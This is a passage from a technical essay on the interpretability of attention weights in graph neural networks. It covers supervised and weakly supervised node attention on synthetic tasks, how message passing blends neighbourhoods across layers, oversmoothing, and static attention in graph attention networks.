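| None | 66 | 30 | 0.79 (by removal) | 97.4 | 80 ± 12 | 79 ± 11 | 0.72 (by removal) |
| Unsupervised | 67 | 26 | 0.77 | 94.6 | 80 ± 23 | 77 ± 22 | 0.78 ± 0.31 |
| Weakly supervised | 68 | 30 | 0.88 | 95.8 | 88.8 | 86 ± 9 | 0.965 |
| Supervised | 88 | 48 | 0.96 | 95.4 | 92.3 | 86 ± 16 | 1.00 |
| True weights given | 99.8 | 99.4 | 1.00 | 96.9 | 94.8 | 95.1 | 1.00 |

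Removal is barely better than unsupervised attention on TRIANGLES, and its average is lower on the digits, so the result on COLORS does not show that removal beats attention in general. The network also gets many answers wrong on TRIANGLES, and if it can't count triangles, there is no particular reason to expect an explanation of it to highlight them.

On the digits, ChebyNet without attention classified 97.4% of the clean images correctly, but the removal scores agreed only moderately with the supposed truth, perhaps because the network was using the background. The runs with unsupervised top-k pooling also suggest this. Their AUC averaged 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.37, so some runs must have ranked the digit's patches mostly above the background and others mostly below it, yet average accuracy on clean images was still 92.9%. A heatmap of the background might therefore be faithful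 to one network and a heatmap of the digit faithful to another. The AUC can't show whether they are, because it measures explanation accuracy, not faithfulness. Either way, premise 5 fails, because networks trained in the same way produce opposite heatmaps.

Supervision helps most on graphs unlike the training data. On large COLORS graphs with new colours, it raised GIN's accuracy from 11% to 89%. Knyazev and colleagues claim that better performance on unfamiliar graphs is the main benefit of node attention, because attention can reduce such a graph to something like the graphs the network trained on. On graphs the same size as the training graphs, attention often made little difference, and on the clean digits ChebyNet did slightly better without it.

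### Why ordinary training misses the right nodes

In COLORS, the attention layer scores each node by applying a single vector $p$ to its raw colour. The best direction for $p$ is [0, 1, 0], which gives green nodes a high score and all others zero. Since the score depends only on colour, a trained network must rank green above both other colours, one of them, or neither. An average AUC of 0.72 therefore combines training runs that ranked green above both with runs that didn't.

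Which of these happens depends mostly on the starting value of $p$. Knyazev and colleagues trained GIN from 100 random starting vectors and measured the cosine of the angle between each one and the right direction (1 means the same direction, −1 the opposite). They also followed three unsupervised runs for up to 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of the usual 300. The run that started at a cosine of 1 reached high accuracy, but those that started at −0.75 and 0.75 got stuck and kept the wrong nodes. With supervised attention, a bad start only slowed training.

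A random starting direction is less likely to be good as the number of features grows. Knyazev and colleagues count a direction as good if its cosine is above 0.5, which happens 25% of the time with three features but only about 2% of the time with 16. Nodes in real datasets often have dozens or hundreds of features.

The length of $p$ also matters, but the AUC doesn't reflect it. Take $p$ = [0, 1, 0] and a threshold of 0.05. In a graph with four green nodes and 16 others, the softmax gives each green node a weight of 0.10 and each other node 0.04, so the threshold keeps exactly the green nodes. With four green nodes and 196 others, the green weights fall to 0.013, and the threshold removes every node. If $p$ is [0, 10, 0] instead, each green node keeps a weight of about 0.249 even in the large graph. The ranking, and so the AUC, is perfect in all three cases. This fits their finding that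 unsupervised training on COLORS worked better with large starting values.

Why doesn't training correct a bad start? Knyazev and colleagues call it a chicken-and-egg problem. The attention layer needs a network that already knows which nodes are useful, and the network needs good attention in order to learn this. Their argument looks at the gradient. Let $X_i = f_i(w)$ be the features that earlier layers, with parameters $w$, compute for node $i$. With the weights held fixed,

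$$\frac{\partial Z_i}{\partial w} = \alpha_i \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial w}.$$

A node's influence on learning is proportional to its current weight. If a red node starts with a weight of 0.04 and a green one with 0.004, the red node counts ten times as much in each update. The rest of the network adapts to red nodes, so moving attention to green nodes then helps less. A layer that comes after attention also learns less from low-weight nodes, because its input is already multiplied by $\alpha_i$. The part of the gradient scaled by $\alpha_i$ is zero for a node below the threshold.

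A mistake can persist for this reason, but the argument doesn't prove that it always will. A more flexible scoring function can do better. When Knyazev and colleagues replaced the vector $p$ with a small two-layer network, unsupervised ChebyNet reached an average AUC of 0.91 on COLORS and 0.92 on the digits. Accuracy on noisy digits rose from 80% to 88%, but accuracy on the larger COLORS graphs was still only 24%. Giving the attention layer more input features barely changed the AUC on COLORS, which was 0.69 compared with the original 0.67.

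Edge attention has a related weakness. *GATE* (2024) examines graph attention networks on problems where each node's own features are enough to predict its label, so the right solution is to ignore the neighbours. The paper finds that the networks can't reliably learn to do this, although attention weights can in principle express it, and attributes the failure to how the attention parameters train.

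Even a small error in the attention weights can lower accuracy significantly. On COLORS, Knyazev and colleagues found that accuracy rises "exponentially" with the AUC and gets close to 100% only when the AUC does too. At an AUC of 0.99, accuracy had already dropped significantly. A single misplaced node is enough to cause this. Suppose a graph has five green nodes and 95 others, and one blue node ranks above all the green ones. Only five of the 475 green/non-green pairs are then in the wrong order, so the AUC is 0.989. But any threshold that keeps all the green nodes also keeps the blue one, and a network that counts the remaining nodes will output six instead of five.

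The steepness is probably due largely to the counting task, in which one extra node makes the answer wrong. Digit classification tolerates less accurate attention. ChebyNet classified 94.6% of clean images correctly with an average AUC of 0.78. On TRIANGLES, Knyazev and colleagues could only partly confirm the pattern, because their models' attention never became accurate enough to reach the steep region. Attention with an AUC of 0.99 would usually be considered an excellent explanation, and it might be one when shown as a heatmap, but it can still fail when used to decide which nodes to delete.

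### Training attention on node removals

Nobody has a list of the true weights for real data. But node removal had worked very well on COLORS without one, so Knyazev and colleagues used removal scores to train attention. They call this weak supervision, and it has four steps:

1. Train a network with the same architecture but no attention or pooling between its layers.
2. Run it on each training graph, first whole and then with each node removed in turn.
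3. Normalise the changes in the prediction, as in the earlier formula, to get a score for each node.
4. Train a new network with attention, using these scores in the penalty term in place of the true weights.

On COLORS, training attention on removal scores worked nearly as well as full supervision. ChebyNet reached an AUC of 0.999 and an accuracy of 73% on large graphs with new colours, compared with 75% using the true weights and 11% using unsupervised attention. On the digits, the AUC rose to 0.965, well above the 0.72 for removal itself, probably because the removal scores used for training came from clean images, while the 0.72 also covers noisy ones.

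The TRIANGLES results show that a better AUC does not always mean a more accurate network. Weak supervision raised the AUC from 0.77 to 0.88 as the weights moved towards the right nodes, but accuracy at counting triangles in the larger graphs was 30%, the same as with no attention.

Knyazev and colleagues then turned to real graphs. In COLLAB, each graph shows a researcher's collaborators, and the task is to identify the researcher's field of physics. In PROTEINS and D&D, each graph is a protein, and the task is to tell enzymes from other proteins. They trained models on small graphs and tested them on sets that included much larger ones. D&D appears twice because they used two size limits for training.

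| Dataset | Nodes, training | Nodes, test | No attention | Unsupervised | Weakly supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLLAB | 32–35 | 32–492 | 65.9 ± 3.4 | 65.7 ± 3.5 | 67.0 ± 1.7 |
| PROTEINS | 4–25 | 6–620 | 74.4 ± 1.0 | 75.6 ± 1.4 | 76.2 ± 0.7 |
| D&D, up to 200 nodes | 30–200 | 201–5,748 | 29.7 ± 4.9 | 51.9 ± 5.3 | 54.3 ± 5.0 |
| D&D, up to 300 nodes | 30–300 | 30–5,748 | 72.7 ± 3.6 | 77.2 ± 2.9 | 78.4 ± 1.1 |

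Weak supervision has the highest average on every dataset, but only by a small margin. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which published the study, objected that the improvement in the submitted version was insignificant given the spread between runs, especially over unsupervised attention. In the published table, the gain over unsupervised attention is still smaller than the unsupervised runs' standard deviation on every dataset. The largest difference is between models with and without attention on D&D with the lower size limit, where even the best result is barely better than a coin toss.

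These datasets provide even less evidence about explanation. They have no true weights, so AUC cannot be computed and the only evidence is example pictures. In these, weakly supervised attention highlights the central nodes of COLLAB graphs and connected chains of amino acids in proteins. Knyazev and colleagues consider these the relevant parts, which is a judgement of plausibility.

In the controlled tasks, an attention layer can represent the right weights, and it learns them when it gets a direct signal. The task error alone is often too weak a signal, even for a problem as easy as counting green nodes, and a network that hasn't learned the right weights can still be highly accurate on familiar graphs. Weak supervision offers a way around this by training the weights to imitate removal scores from another network. The weights are then only as good as those scores, and they describe the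 new network only if it has come to depend on the same nodes. To explain a single prediction, it is more direct to compute removal scores on the network that made it.

### Later work on the same tasks

The tasks have stayed in use longer than the networks. *Graph Representation Learning with Individualization and Refinement* (2022) uses TRIANGLES to test whether a network can handle larger graphs, and *Generative Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (2025) uses MNIST-75SP as one of its tests on unfamiliar data.

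Threshold pooling has also become a standard tool. PyTorch Geometric, a software library for GNNs, offers it as an alternative to top-k in *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.pool.topk_pool*. A companion program, *colors_topk_pool.py*, trains a GIN on COLORS with supervised attention and includes a disabled line that would initialise $p$ in the correct direction. The program computes each node's weight from its raw colour but applies it after the first round of message passing. A green node's weight therefore scales a vector that already includes its neighbours' colours, so even here premise 2 (the weighted thing is an identifiable part of the input) doesn't strictly hold.

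Others have tried to give edge attention the direct training signal it lacks. *HopGAT* (2020) points out that the supervision used by Knyazev and colleagues is tied to its task, so it doesn't carry over directly to labelling nodes. It instead trains attention on the number of hops between nodes. *Causal-Based Supervision of Attention in Graph Neural Network* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) stays closer to weak supervision. It replaces a layer's learned weights with others, such as random ones or ones that ignore all neighbours, and measures how much the prediction changes. Training then rewards the network when the learned weights favour the correct label more than the replacements do. The method needs no second network and improved accuracy on standard benchmarks. It makes premise 1 more likely to hold, since the weights have to affect the prediction, but they can do so as a set without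 each one being a good measure of its own edge.

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) came closest to a replication in *On Exploring Node-feature and Graph-structure Diversities for Node Drop Graph Pooling*. They reran COLORS and TRIANGLES with unsupervised top-k pooling, and accuracy again fell sharply on larger graphs, from 70.4% to 30.2% on COLORS. They then gave each node several scores instead of one, ranked nodes by the absolute size of their scores, and randomly excluded some nodes from selection during training. Accuracy on COLORS rose to 99.96% at the original size and 82.6% on larger graphs, still without any supervision of the weights. On TRIANGLES, accuracy at the original size rose only from 45.0% to 47.3%.

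Liu and colleagues designed the absolute values to keep nodes with dissimilar features. On COLORS, the absolute values may also reduce the problem of bad starting values, because a vector that points directly away from green now selects green nodes just as well as one that points towards it. If so, the failure found in 2019 was partly due to one scoring rule rather than to node attention in general. Better accuracy doesn't establish that the new scores are good explanations, but Liu and colleagues also compared the scores with the effects of removing nodes on four real datasets. Using several scores per node improved the agreement.

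They also offer a reason why nearby nodes get similar weights. When the score is a projection onto $p$, two nodes' scores can't differ by more than their feature vectors do:

$$|s_1 - s_2| \le \lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert.$$

Message passing tends to make the features of connected nodes more alike, so their scores become more alike too, even if only one of the nodes matters to the answer. In the examples, ordinary pooling kept nodes that were clustered in one part of the graph. On a heatmap, such a cluster looks like an important region, but similar features could produce it around a single important node.

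## What a weight refers to at different depths

Knyazev and colleagues applied attention to the raw colours in COLORS, but to features from hidden layers in TRIANGLES and MNIST-75SP. They explain in their appendix that attention gets a stronger signal from deeper features, which helps performance. But deeper features contain information about many surrounding nodes, so a node's importance "represents the importance of an entire neighborhood", and the weights become harder to interpret. They consider attention near the input more reasonable for anyone who wants to interpret predictions.

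Both halves of the remark are plausible. Mixing can strengthen a signal by averaging out noise, as Scholkemper, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2024) also note in *Residual Connections and Normalization Can Provably Prevent Oversmoothing in GNNs*. If three neighbouring nodes carry the same signal with independent errors, their average has a third of the error variance. But the remark is weak evidence, because the layer changed along with the task and the published tables never compare early and late attention on the same problem. The claim about interpretation doesn't initially need this comparison, because much of it follows from arithmetic.

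### Converting deep weights into input weights

Suppose that every layer only averages. Let $P$ be the matrix in which $P_{ij}$ is the share of node $j$ in the average that node $i$ computes, so that each row adds up to 1. After $k$ layers the features are $P^k X W$, where $X$ holds the raw features and $W$ is the product of the layers' learned matrices. $W$ mixes the numbers within each node's vector but moves nothing between nodes. If the readout is a weighted sum with attention weights $\alpha$, the result is

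$$z = \alpha^\top P^k X W = \beta^\top X W, \qquad \beta^\top = \alpha^\top P^k.$$

Applying attention weights $\alpha$ to the deep features has exactly the same effect as applying a corresponding set of weights $\beta$ to the raw nodes. Both sets add up to 1 and can be used to colour the nodes, but the two heatmaps can look very different.

Take five nodes in a row, 1–2–3–4–5, and let each node average itself and its neighbours. After two layers, node 3 holds

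$$\frac{x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3 + 2x_4 + x_5}{9}.$$

Putting all the attention on node 3 now gives it only one third of the readout, the largest share possible under any attention map. Its share never falls below one sixth, so attention at this depth can neither isolate node 3 nor exclude it.

The result is worse for node 1, at the end of the row. The table shows the input weights $\beta$ when all the attention is on node 1.

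| Layers before attention | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

From the third layer on, a heatmap that highlights only node 1 reflects node 2's input more than node 1's. Full attention on node 5 gives the same rows in reverse order. After 16 layers, the heatmaps for node 1 and node 5 correspond to nearly the same input weights, which differ by at most about 0.03 at any node.

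Two different attention maps can give exactly the same input weights. After one layer, the attention maps (0.4, 0, 0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0, 0, 0.4) have no highlighted node in common. In the first map, node 1's vector is half $x_1$ and half $x_2$, which gives each of them 0.2, and node 4's vector gives 0.2 to each of $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$. The second map also gives every input 0.2, so the two maps produce the same output whatever the features are. This goes further than Jain and Wallace's alternative weights, which they had to search for separately for each text. Exact matches depend on the graph, however. On a path of four nodes, $P$ has an inverse, so two different attention maps always give different input weights.

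Mixing is fastest where nodes have many neighbours. *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses a graph of Reddit posts with an average of 492 neighbours per post. If each layer takes a plain average of a post's vector and its neighbours' vectors, a post with that many neighbours contributes about 0.2% of its own vector after one layer.

The formula for $\beta$ assumes linear layers, a weighted-sum readout and no further message passing after the attention. It also treats $\alpha$ as given, although the network computes $\alpha$ from the features. If the layers average differently from one another, a product of their matrices replaces $P^k$. Knyazev and colleagues' deep attention does not meet these assumptions, because their networks for TRIANGLES and the digits have nonlinear layers and take a maximum at the end. The maximum is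 taken separately for each number in the vector and can come from a different node each time, so no single set of input weights describes the whole readout. The chosen values still come from vectors that mix neighbourhoods.

### What nonlinear layers change

Most GNNs apply a nonlinear function after each averaging step, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. On the path, raw features reach node 3 after two layers by nine routes, three each through nodes 2, 3 and 4. Without a ReLU, each route counts for 1/9. If the ReLU outputs zero at node 2 in the first layer, the three routes through node 2 contribute nothing. The remaining six give nodes 1 to 5 shares of 0, 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6, so node 4 counts as much as node 3. On another input, the ReLU may remove different routes, which changes the input weights even if the attention weights stay the same.

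Xu and colleagues measure these shares with derivatives. The influence of node $y$ on node $x$ is the amount by which small changes in $y$'s raw features change $x$'s features after $k$ layers:

$$I(x,y) = \sum_{a,b} \left| \frac{\partial h_{x,a}^{k}}{\partial h_{y,b}^{0}} \right|, \qquad I_x(y) = \frac{I(x,y)}{\sum_z I(x,z)}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ index the entries of the two vectors. The normalised scores $I_x(y)$ sum to 1 over all nodes $y$, and Xu and colleagues call them the influence distribution of $x$.

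They prove that, for networks that average, the influence distribution of $x$ equals, in expectation, the distribution of a random walker's position after $k$ steps. The walker starts at $x$ and at each step moves to a random neighbour or stays put, with each option equally likely. The position probabilities are row $x$ of $P^k$, so the linear formula still holds on average.

The proof writes the derivative as a sum over all routes from $y$ to $x$. Each route contributes the product of the averaging shares and learned weights along it, or 0 if a ReLU closes it. Xu and colleagues assume that every route is open with the same probability. The learned weights and that probability then contribute the same factor for every $y$, which cancels when the scores are normalised. This assumption may not hold in a trained network, because training can make the ReLUs close some routes more often than others.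 Xu and colleagues call their assumptions somewhat simplifying, but they found that heatmaps of influence in trained networks looked much like those of random walks. $P^k$ is therefore a sensible first estimate of what a deep weight covers, though the derivatives themselves are better for a particular prediction.

There is also a limit that does not depend on random ReLUs. Navuluru, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation*, restate an earlier bound of the form

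$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_v^{k}}{\partial h_u^{0}} \right\rVert \le C^k \, (\hat{A}^k)_{vu},$$

where $C$ reflects how strongly a layer can amplify its input and $\hat{A}$ is the graph's connection matrix, rescaled by the number of neighbours. Within the receptive field, a node with few routes to $v$ can have only a little influence unless the layers amplify strongly. The bound does not work in the other direction, because a node with many routes may still have no effect. Navuluru and colleagues add that even the receptive field's limit of $k$ hops holds only if every message depends on nothing beyond the edge and the two nodes it joins. An earlier attention layer with a softmax over the whole graph would break this condition.

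Random walks also explain why a single heatmap can mix different scales. In a social network, Xu and colleagues started one walk in the densely connected core and another in a sparse, tree-like part. The first quickly covered almost the entire graph. The second stayed among a small fraction of the nodes until it reached the core after five steps, then suddenly spread. Two nodes with equal attention weights in the same layer can therefore have the same colour on a heatmap even though one represents a handful of nodes and the other represents most of the network.

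### Dropping a node after message passing

Top-k and threshold pooling delete nodes altogether, so they appear to guarantee more firmly than small weights do that those nodes don't affect the prediction. Knyazev and colleagues claim that the network then decides only from the remaining nodes, but they limit this claim to pooling at the input layer. In deeper layers, as in the path, the remaining nodes can already contain information from the deleted ones.

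After one layer of averaging, suppose a pooling step deletes node 3. Nodes 2 and 4 remain, and $x_3$ makes up a third of each of their vectors. In a plain average over the four remaining nodes, $x_3$ has a weight of about 0.17, compared with 0.20 before the deletion. A later layer could even recover it exactly. Node 1 holds $h_1 = (x_1 + x_2)/2$ and node 2 holds $h_2 = (x_1 + x_2 + x_3)/3$, so

$$x_3 = 3h_2 - 2h_1.$$

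To remove all trace of $x_3$ after one layer, the network would have to delete nodes 2, 3 and 4. After two layers, all five nodes contain some of $x_3$, so any node kept by pooling still contains part of it. Even if pooling deletes most of a neighbourhood at once, the remaining nodes next to the deleted ones still contain information from them.

A node that pooling deletes after a round of message passing may still affect the prediction, because its neighbours may already have received its features. Even a node deleted before the first round may have affected the other weights through the softmax. Users who see a node greyed out in a picture of the pooled graph will probably overlook this and conclude that the prediction did not use it.

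### Where a weight comes from and where it acts

"Attention at layer two" can mean that the network computes the weight from second-layer features (the computing depth) or that it multiplies second-layer features by the weight (the applying depth). These depths are often the same, but they can differ.

| | Weight multiplies raw features | Weight multiplies deep features |
|---|---|---|
| **Computed from raw features** | Knyazev and colleagues' attention on COLORS | The example program for COLORS in PyTorch Geometric |
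| **Computed from deep features** | A separate GNN scores the nodes, and the weights multiply the original graph | Knyazev and colleagues' attention on TRIANGLES and the digits, and later layers of graph attention networks |

The applying depth determines whose information the weight lets through, which is the subject of premise 2 (the thing weighted is an identifiable part of the input). The computing depth determines which nodes can change the weight. For a readout $z = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$ on raw nodes with one number each, the derivative separates the two:

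$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_j} = \alpha_j + \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial \alpha_i}{\partial x_j}.$$

A heatmap of the weights shows the first term. The second term is the effect of node $j$ on the weights of all nodes. This term is present even when attention is computed from raw features, because the softmax normalizes over all nodes, but deep features add an effect that depends on which nodes are adjacent.

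Suppose each node on the path has a colour and a number, and the network gives nearly all its attention to nodes that have a green neighbour. If only node 4 is green, nodes 3 and 5 share nearly all the weight, and the output is close to the average of their numbers. Node 4 gets almost no weight, yet its colour is the reason those numbers enter the output rather than others, and changing that colour would change the whole heatmap. The weights therefore correctly show which nodes' numbers contributed to the output, but not which nodes would have changed the prediction if they had been different.

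A large computing depth can also make attention rank the wrong node first. Let node 2 be the only green node, and let attention score each node by how green its vector is after one layer of averaging. Node 1 has only one neighbour, so its vector is half green, while the vectors of nodes 2 and 3 are one third green. The AUC for finding the green node is 0.625, even though the scoring rule ranks the vectors perfectly by how green they are. After two layers, node 1's vector is still greener than node 2's, at 0.42 compared with 0.39. A network can avoid this particular mistake if it keeps a node's own features separate from those of its neighbours, which plain averaging does not do.

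Magister and Liò's layer computes attention between concept vectors instead of ordinary hidden features. A concept vector records how strongly a node belongs to each of a set of learned groups, which makes it easier to see what kind of node receives high attention weights. After the first layer, however, a node's concept vector comes from message passing, so a weight between two concepts still can't be traced to the original features of just two nodes.

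Many models designed to explain their own predictions compute weights deep in one network and apply them to the original graph, an approach examined in a later section. This makes clear what each weight multiplies, but it doesn't guarantee that the explanation is right. The models with green and violet nodes that Azzolin and colleagues constructed also highlight nodes of the input graph, but their explanations are unrelated to the rule the models follow.

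### Oversmoothing

In the table for node 1, the input weights approach (2, 3, 3, 3, 2)/13, whichever node attention selects. This is oversmoothing, the tendency of node features to become more similar as layers are added. Definitions differ between papers, as *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?* (2025) points out, but most describe features that converge to a common vector or to multiples of a common vector.

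Attention might be expected to prevent this, because a network could learn to ignore neighbours that would blur a node's features. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Oversmoothing in Attention-Based Graph Neural Networks*, proved that under fairly general conditions it cannot. They measure how far the node features $X$ are from being identical by

$$\mu(X) = \lVert X - \mathbf{1}\gamma_X \rVert_F,$$

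where $\gamma_X$ is the average feature vector, $\mathbf{1}$ copies it to every node, and the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared differences. Their theorem gives constants $C$ and $q < 1$ such that $\mu(X^{(t)}) \le C q^t$ after $t$ layers.

If the features stay bounded, the attention scores do too, and a softmax of bounded scores can't produce a weight of zero. With three scores between −3 and 3, for instance, the smallest possible weight is about 0.0012. Every edge therefore keeps some minimum weight in every layer, and attention never disconnects the graph. In the linear case, the features after several layers are $P^{(t)} \cdots P^{(0)} X W$, with a different attention matrix for each layer instead of a power of a single matrix $P$. A long product of matrices that all have this minimum on the same edges approaches a matrix with identical rows.

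For attention in the readout, identical rows are fatal. If every row of the product equals $r$, then $\alpha^\top \mathbf{1} r^\top = r^\top$ for any weights $\alpha$ that add up to 1. The input weights no longer depend on the attention map at all. Well before that limit, $\mu(X)$ restricts what attention can do, because

$$\alpha^\top X - \gamma_X = \sum_i \alpha_i (X_i - \gamma_X),$$

and the length of this vector is at most $\mu(X)$. So no attention map can move the readout further than $\mu(X)$ from the plain average. The scores converge along with the features, and the softmax then approaches uniform weights. Premise 1, that the weight governs how much of the signal passes, may still be formally true, but there is hardly any difference left between the signals.

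The theorem requires a connected graph with self-loops or at least one cycle of odd length. The attention function must be continuous, the products of the learned matrices must stay bounded, and the nonlinear function must not enlarge its input or change its sign. For ReLU, at least once in every fixed number of layers, each feature must also be negative at some node. Navuluru and colleagues therefore describe the result as conditional, although Wu and colleagues present it as a definitive answer.

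The experiments fit the theory. Wu and colleagues trained graph attention networks and ordinary graph convolutional networks with 128 layers on six datasets, with five settings of the nonlinear function. The differences between nodes shrank exponentially in both kinds of network, but noticeably more slowly with attention. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that the collapse comes sooner when attention is close to uniform than when it is sharply concentrated.

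Few people use networks of that depth. Xu and colleagues tested one to six layers on the citation datasets Cora and Citeseer, and ordinary graph convolution and attention networks did best with two or three. *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more* (2025) questions whether oversmoothing is a real issue, and describes the loss of useful differences between nodes as only a potential result. Blending in the first two or three layers is the more common problem for explanations. A two-layer network may show no harmful oversmoothing and still leave node 3 with just a third of its own vector.

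The measure $\mu$ can also mislead in both directions. It falls if all features shrink towards zero, even when the nodes remain proportionally as different as before and a later layer could enlarge the features again. It can also stay high when the features converge to multiples of one vector. Navuluru and colleagues report a 2026 analysis in which this convergence happened across many kinds of GNN, while a common measure of oversmoothing failed to detect the deterioration at around ten layers. Once features have converged this way, attention can change the length of the readout but not its direction. In a standard graph convolutional network, the multiples depend on how many neighbours a node has. An attention layer that projects such features onto a vector would therefore rank the nodes by their number of neighbours, in ascending or descending order, and a chemist or analyst could easily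 mistake the ranking for a finding about the nodes' content.

### Skip connections and strong self-weights

Wu and colleagues' theorem covers layers without skip connections, also called residual connections, and most later replies concern networks that have them. In *Residual connections provably mitigate oversmoothing in graph neural networks*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) use a normalised measure of similarity between nodes to show that these connections reduce or prevent oversmoothing for several broad families of parameters.

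Xu and colleagues found that residual connections make influence resemble a lazy random walk, in which the walker is more likely to stay put. If the walker on the path stays put with probability 0.4 and otherwise takes an ordinary step, node 3's share of its own vector after two layers rises from 33% to 44%. A weight on node 3 then refers more to node 3 itself, though most of the vector still comes from other nodes.

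Scholkemper and colleagues study a stronger version, which adds the raw features back at every layer:

$$X^{(t+1)} = (1-\eta) A X^{(t)} W_1^{(t)} + \eta X^{(0)} W_2^{(t)}.$$

Here $A$ spreads features along the edges and $\eta$ sets the strength of the restart. For linear layers with random weights, as in a network before training, part of the original signal provably survives each layer with high probability. On the path, with plain averaging and $\eta = 0.2$, node 3 keeps about 42% of its own vector even after infinitely many layers, which is more than it keeps after one layer without a restart. Restarts don't help if all nodes start with the same features.

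Batch normalisation, which rescales each feature across the nodes, also prevents complete collapse. But Scholkemper and colleagues show that the features then converge to a few patterns that depend on the graph's connections. Attention can still distinguish the nodes, but increasingly by their position in the graph.

The above applies to skip connections inside the message passing, before the attention. A network may well also have a skip connection around the attention layer, which violates premise 3 (the signal has no other route).

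Xu and colleagues propose jumping knowledge networks, which pass every layer's features directly to the last layer and combine them there. When the features are combined by taking the maximum, influence corresponds to a mixture of walks of zero to $k$ steps, and the mixture differs between nodes. In a six-layer example, a node attached to a heavily cited paper drew mostly on itself, while nodes in a small community drew on that community. This may well be a better representation, but it makes a heatmap of final weights harder to read because the relevant depth varies from node to node.

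An attention weight in a deep layer refers most closely to a single node when that node has strong self-weights. If a node's weight on itself is 0.9 in each of three layers of a graph attention network, and the layers are otherwise linear, the node makes up at least $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ of its final vector. Multiplying a node's self-weights is therefore a quick way to check how far a deep weight still refers to that node. Finding out where the rest of the vector comes from requires tracing the edge weights through all the layers.

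Ordinary training makes such self-weights hard to reach. *GATE* explains why with two neighbours, $i$ and $j$, that should ignore each other. A change in the attention parameters that lowers $j$'s weight relative to $i$'s own at node $i$ tends to raise $i$'s weight relative to $j$'s own at node $j$. Suppressing both takes large parameters, and the larger they are, the more slowly they change during training. The paper therefore uses separate parameters for a node's score of itself and its scores of its neighbours. Networks with this change learned to ignore neighbours when the task required it. A weight in a deep layer can therefore still refer to a single node, but one has to inspect the self-weights to tell whether it does.

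### When the relevant unit is a neighbourhood

For some tasks, however, the explanation needs blending. A triangle consists of three nodes, but the raw features in TRIANGLES record only how many neighbours each node has, not whether those neighbours are joined to each other. Attention computed from raw features alone can at best exploit the fact that well-connected nodes belong to more triangles.

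Consider three nodes $a$, $b$ and $c$ that form a triangle, with a fourth node $d$ attached to $c$. After one layer of averaging, node $a$ holds $(a + b + c)/3$. If attention at this depth falls entirely on $a$, a heatmap highlights only that node, but the corresponding input weights are one third for each node in the triangle. The deep weight correctly describes the triangle's contribution, but drawing it as a single dot is a mistake. After two layers, 92% of $a$'s vector comes from the triangle and 8% from $d$.

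How well a weight corresponds to a chemical unit depends on whether the depth matches the unit's size. In a ring of six carbons, opposite atoms are three bonds apart, so a weight after one layer covers only an atom and its two neighbours, which is half the ring. After three layers of averaging in benzene, with hydrogens left out, an atom's own input makes up 26% of its representation, its two neighbours' inputs 22% each, the next two 11% each and the opposite atom's 7%. In a larger molecule, the same weight also covers atoms outside the ring, up to three bonds from the atom. One depth can't suit all functional groups, because they vary in size while every node in a layer draws on inputs from the same number of hops.

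Even a good fit doesn't prove that the network detected the unit. If all nodes have the same features, ordinary message passing can't distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles, because every node in both graphs has two identical neighbours. Attention could then fall on a region that happens to contain a triangle even though no part of the network detected it.

Colouring the whole region by $\beta$ avoids the single dot, but it can highlight too much. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues prove in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable and Domain Invariant GNNs* that for ordinary GNNs that never give two different inputs the same output, perfectly faithful explanations are completely uninformative. In such a network, changing any node in the receptive field changes the output, so a perfectly faithful explanation can't leave any of them out. Their result does not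 apply to modular designs, such as self-explainable GNNs. For an ordinary deep network, the graded weights $\beta$ or the measured influences are more useful than a yes-or-no selection because they show how much each node counts.

This also affects how to interpret the earlier AUC figures for TRIANGLES and the digits. Knyazev and colleagues compared weights on hidden features with true weights on single nodes, yet weakly supervised attention still scored high, which is possible because the relevant nodes lie together. The corners of a triangle are neighbours, and the bright patches of a digit form continuous strokes, so a weight on a patch's neighbourhood mostly covers other bright patches. A high AUC on such graphs is therefore good evidence that deep attention found the right region, but much weaker evidence that it could pick out one relevant atom among irrelevant neighbours.

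## Edge attention across several layers

Edge attention is hard to interpret partly because neighbourhoods blend, and partly because a graph attention network (GAT) computes a new weight for every edge in every layer. Each layer passes on only a share of what it receives from the previous one. Interpreting the network therefore requires knowing what a single weight means and how to combine the weights along a path.

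### One ranking for every node

Veličković and colleagues score the message from node $j$ to node $i$ with

$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(a^\top [W h_i \,\|\, W h_j]\big).$$

Here $\|$ joins two vectors end to end, $a$ and $W$ are learned, and LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.2.

The formula seems to judge each pair of nodes, but Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, proved that it does much less. Split $a$ into a half $a_1$ that multiplies the receiver and a half $a_2$ that multiplies the sender. The score becomes

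$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}(r_i + s_j), \qquad r_i = a_1^\top W h_i, \quad s_j = a_2^\top W h_j.$$

LeakyReLU and the softmax that turns scores into weights both preserve order, so the neighbour with the largest $s_j$ gets the largest weight whatever $r_i$ is. Every node in the graph therefore ranks its neighbours by the same $s_j$ values. Brody and colleagues call this static attention.

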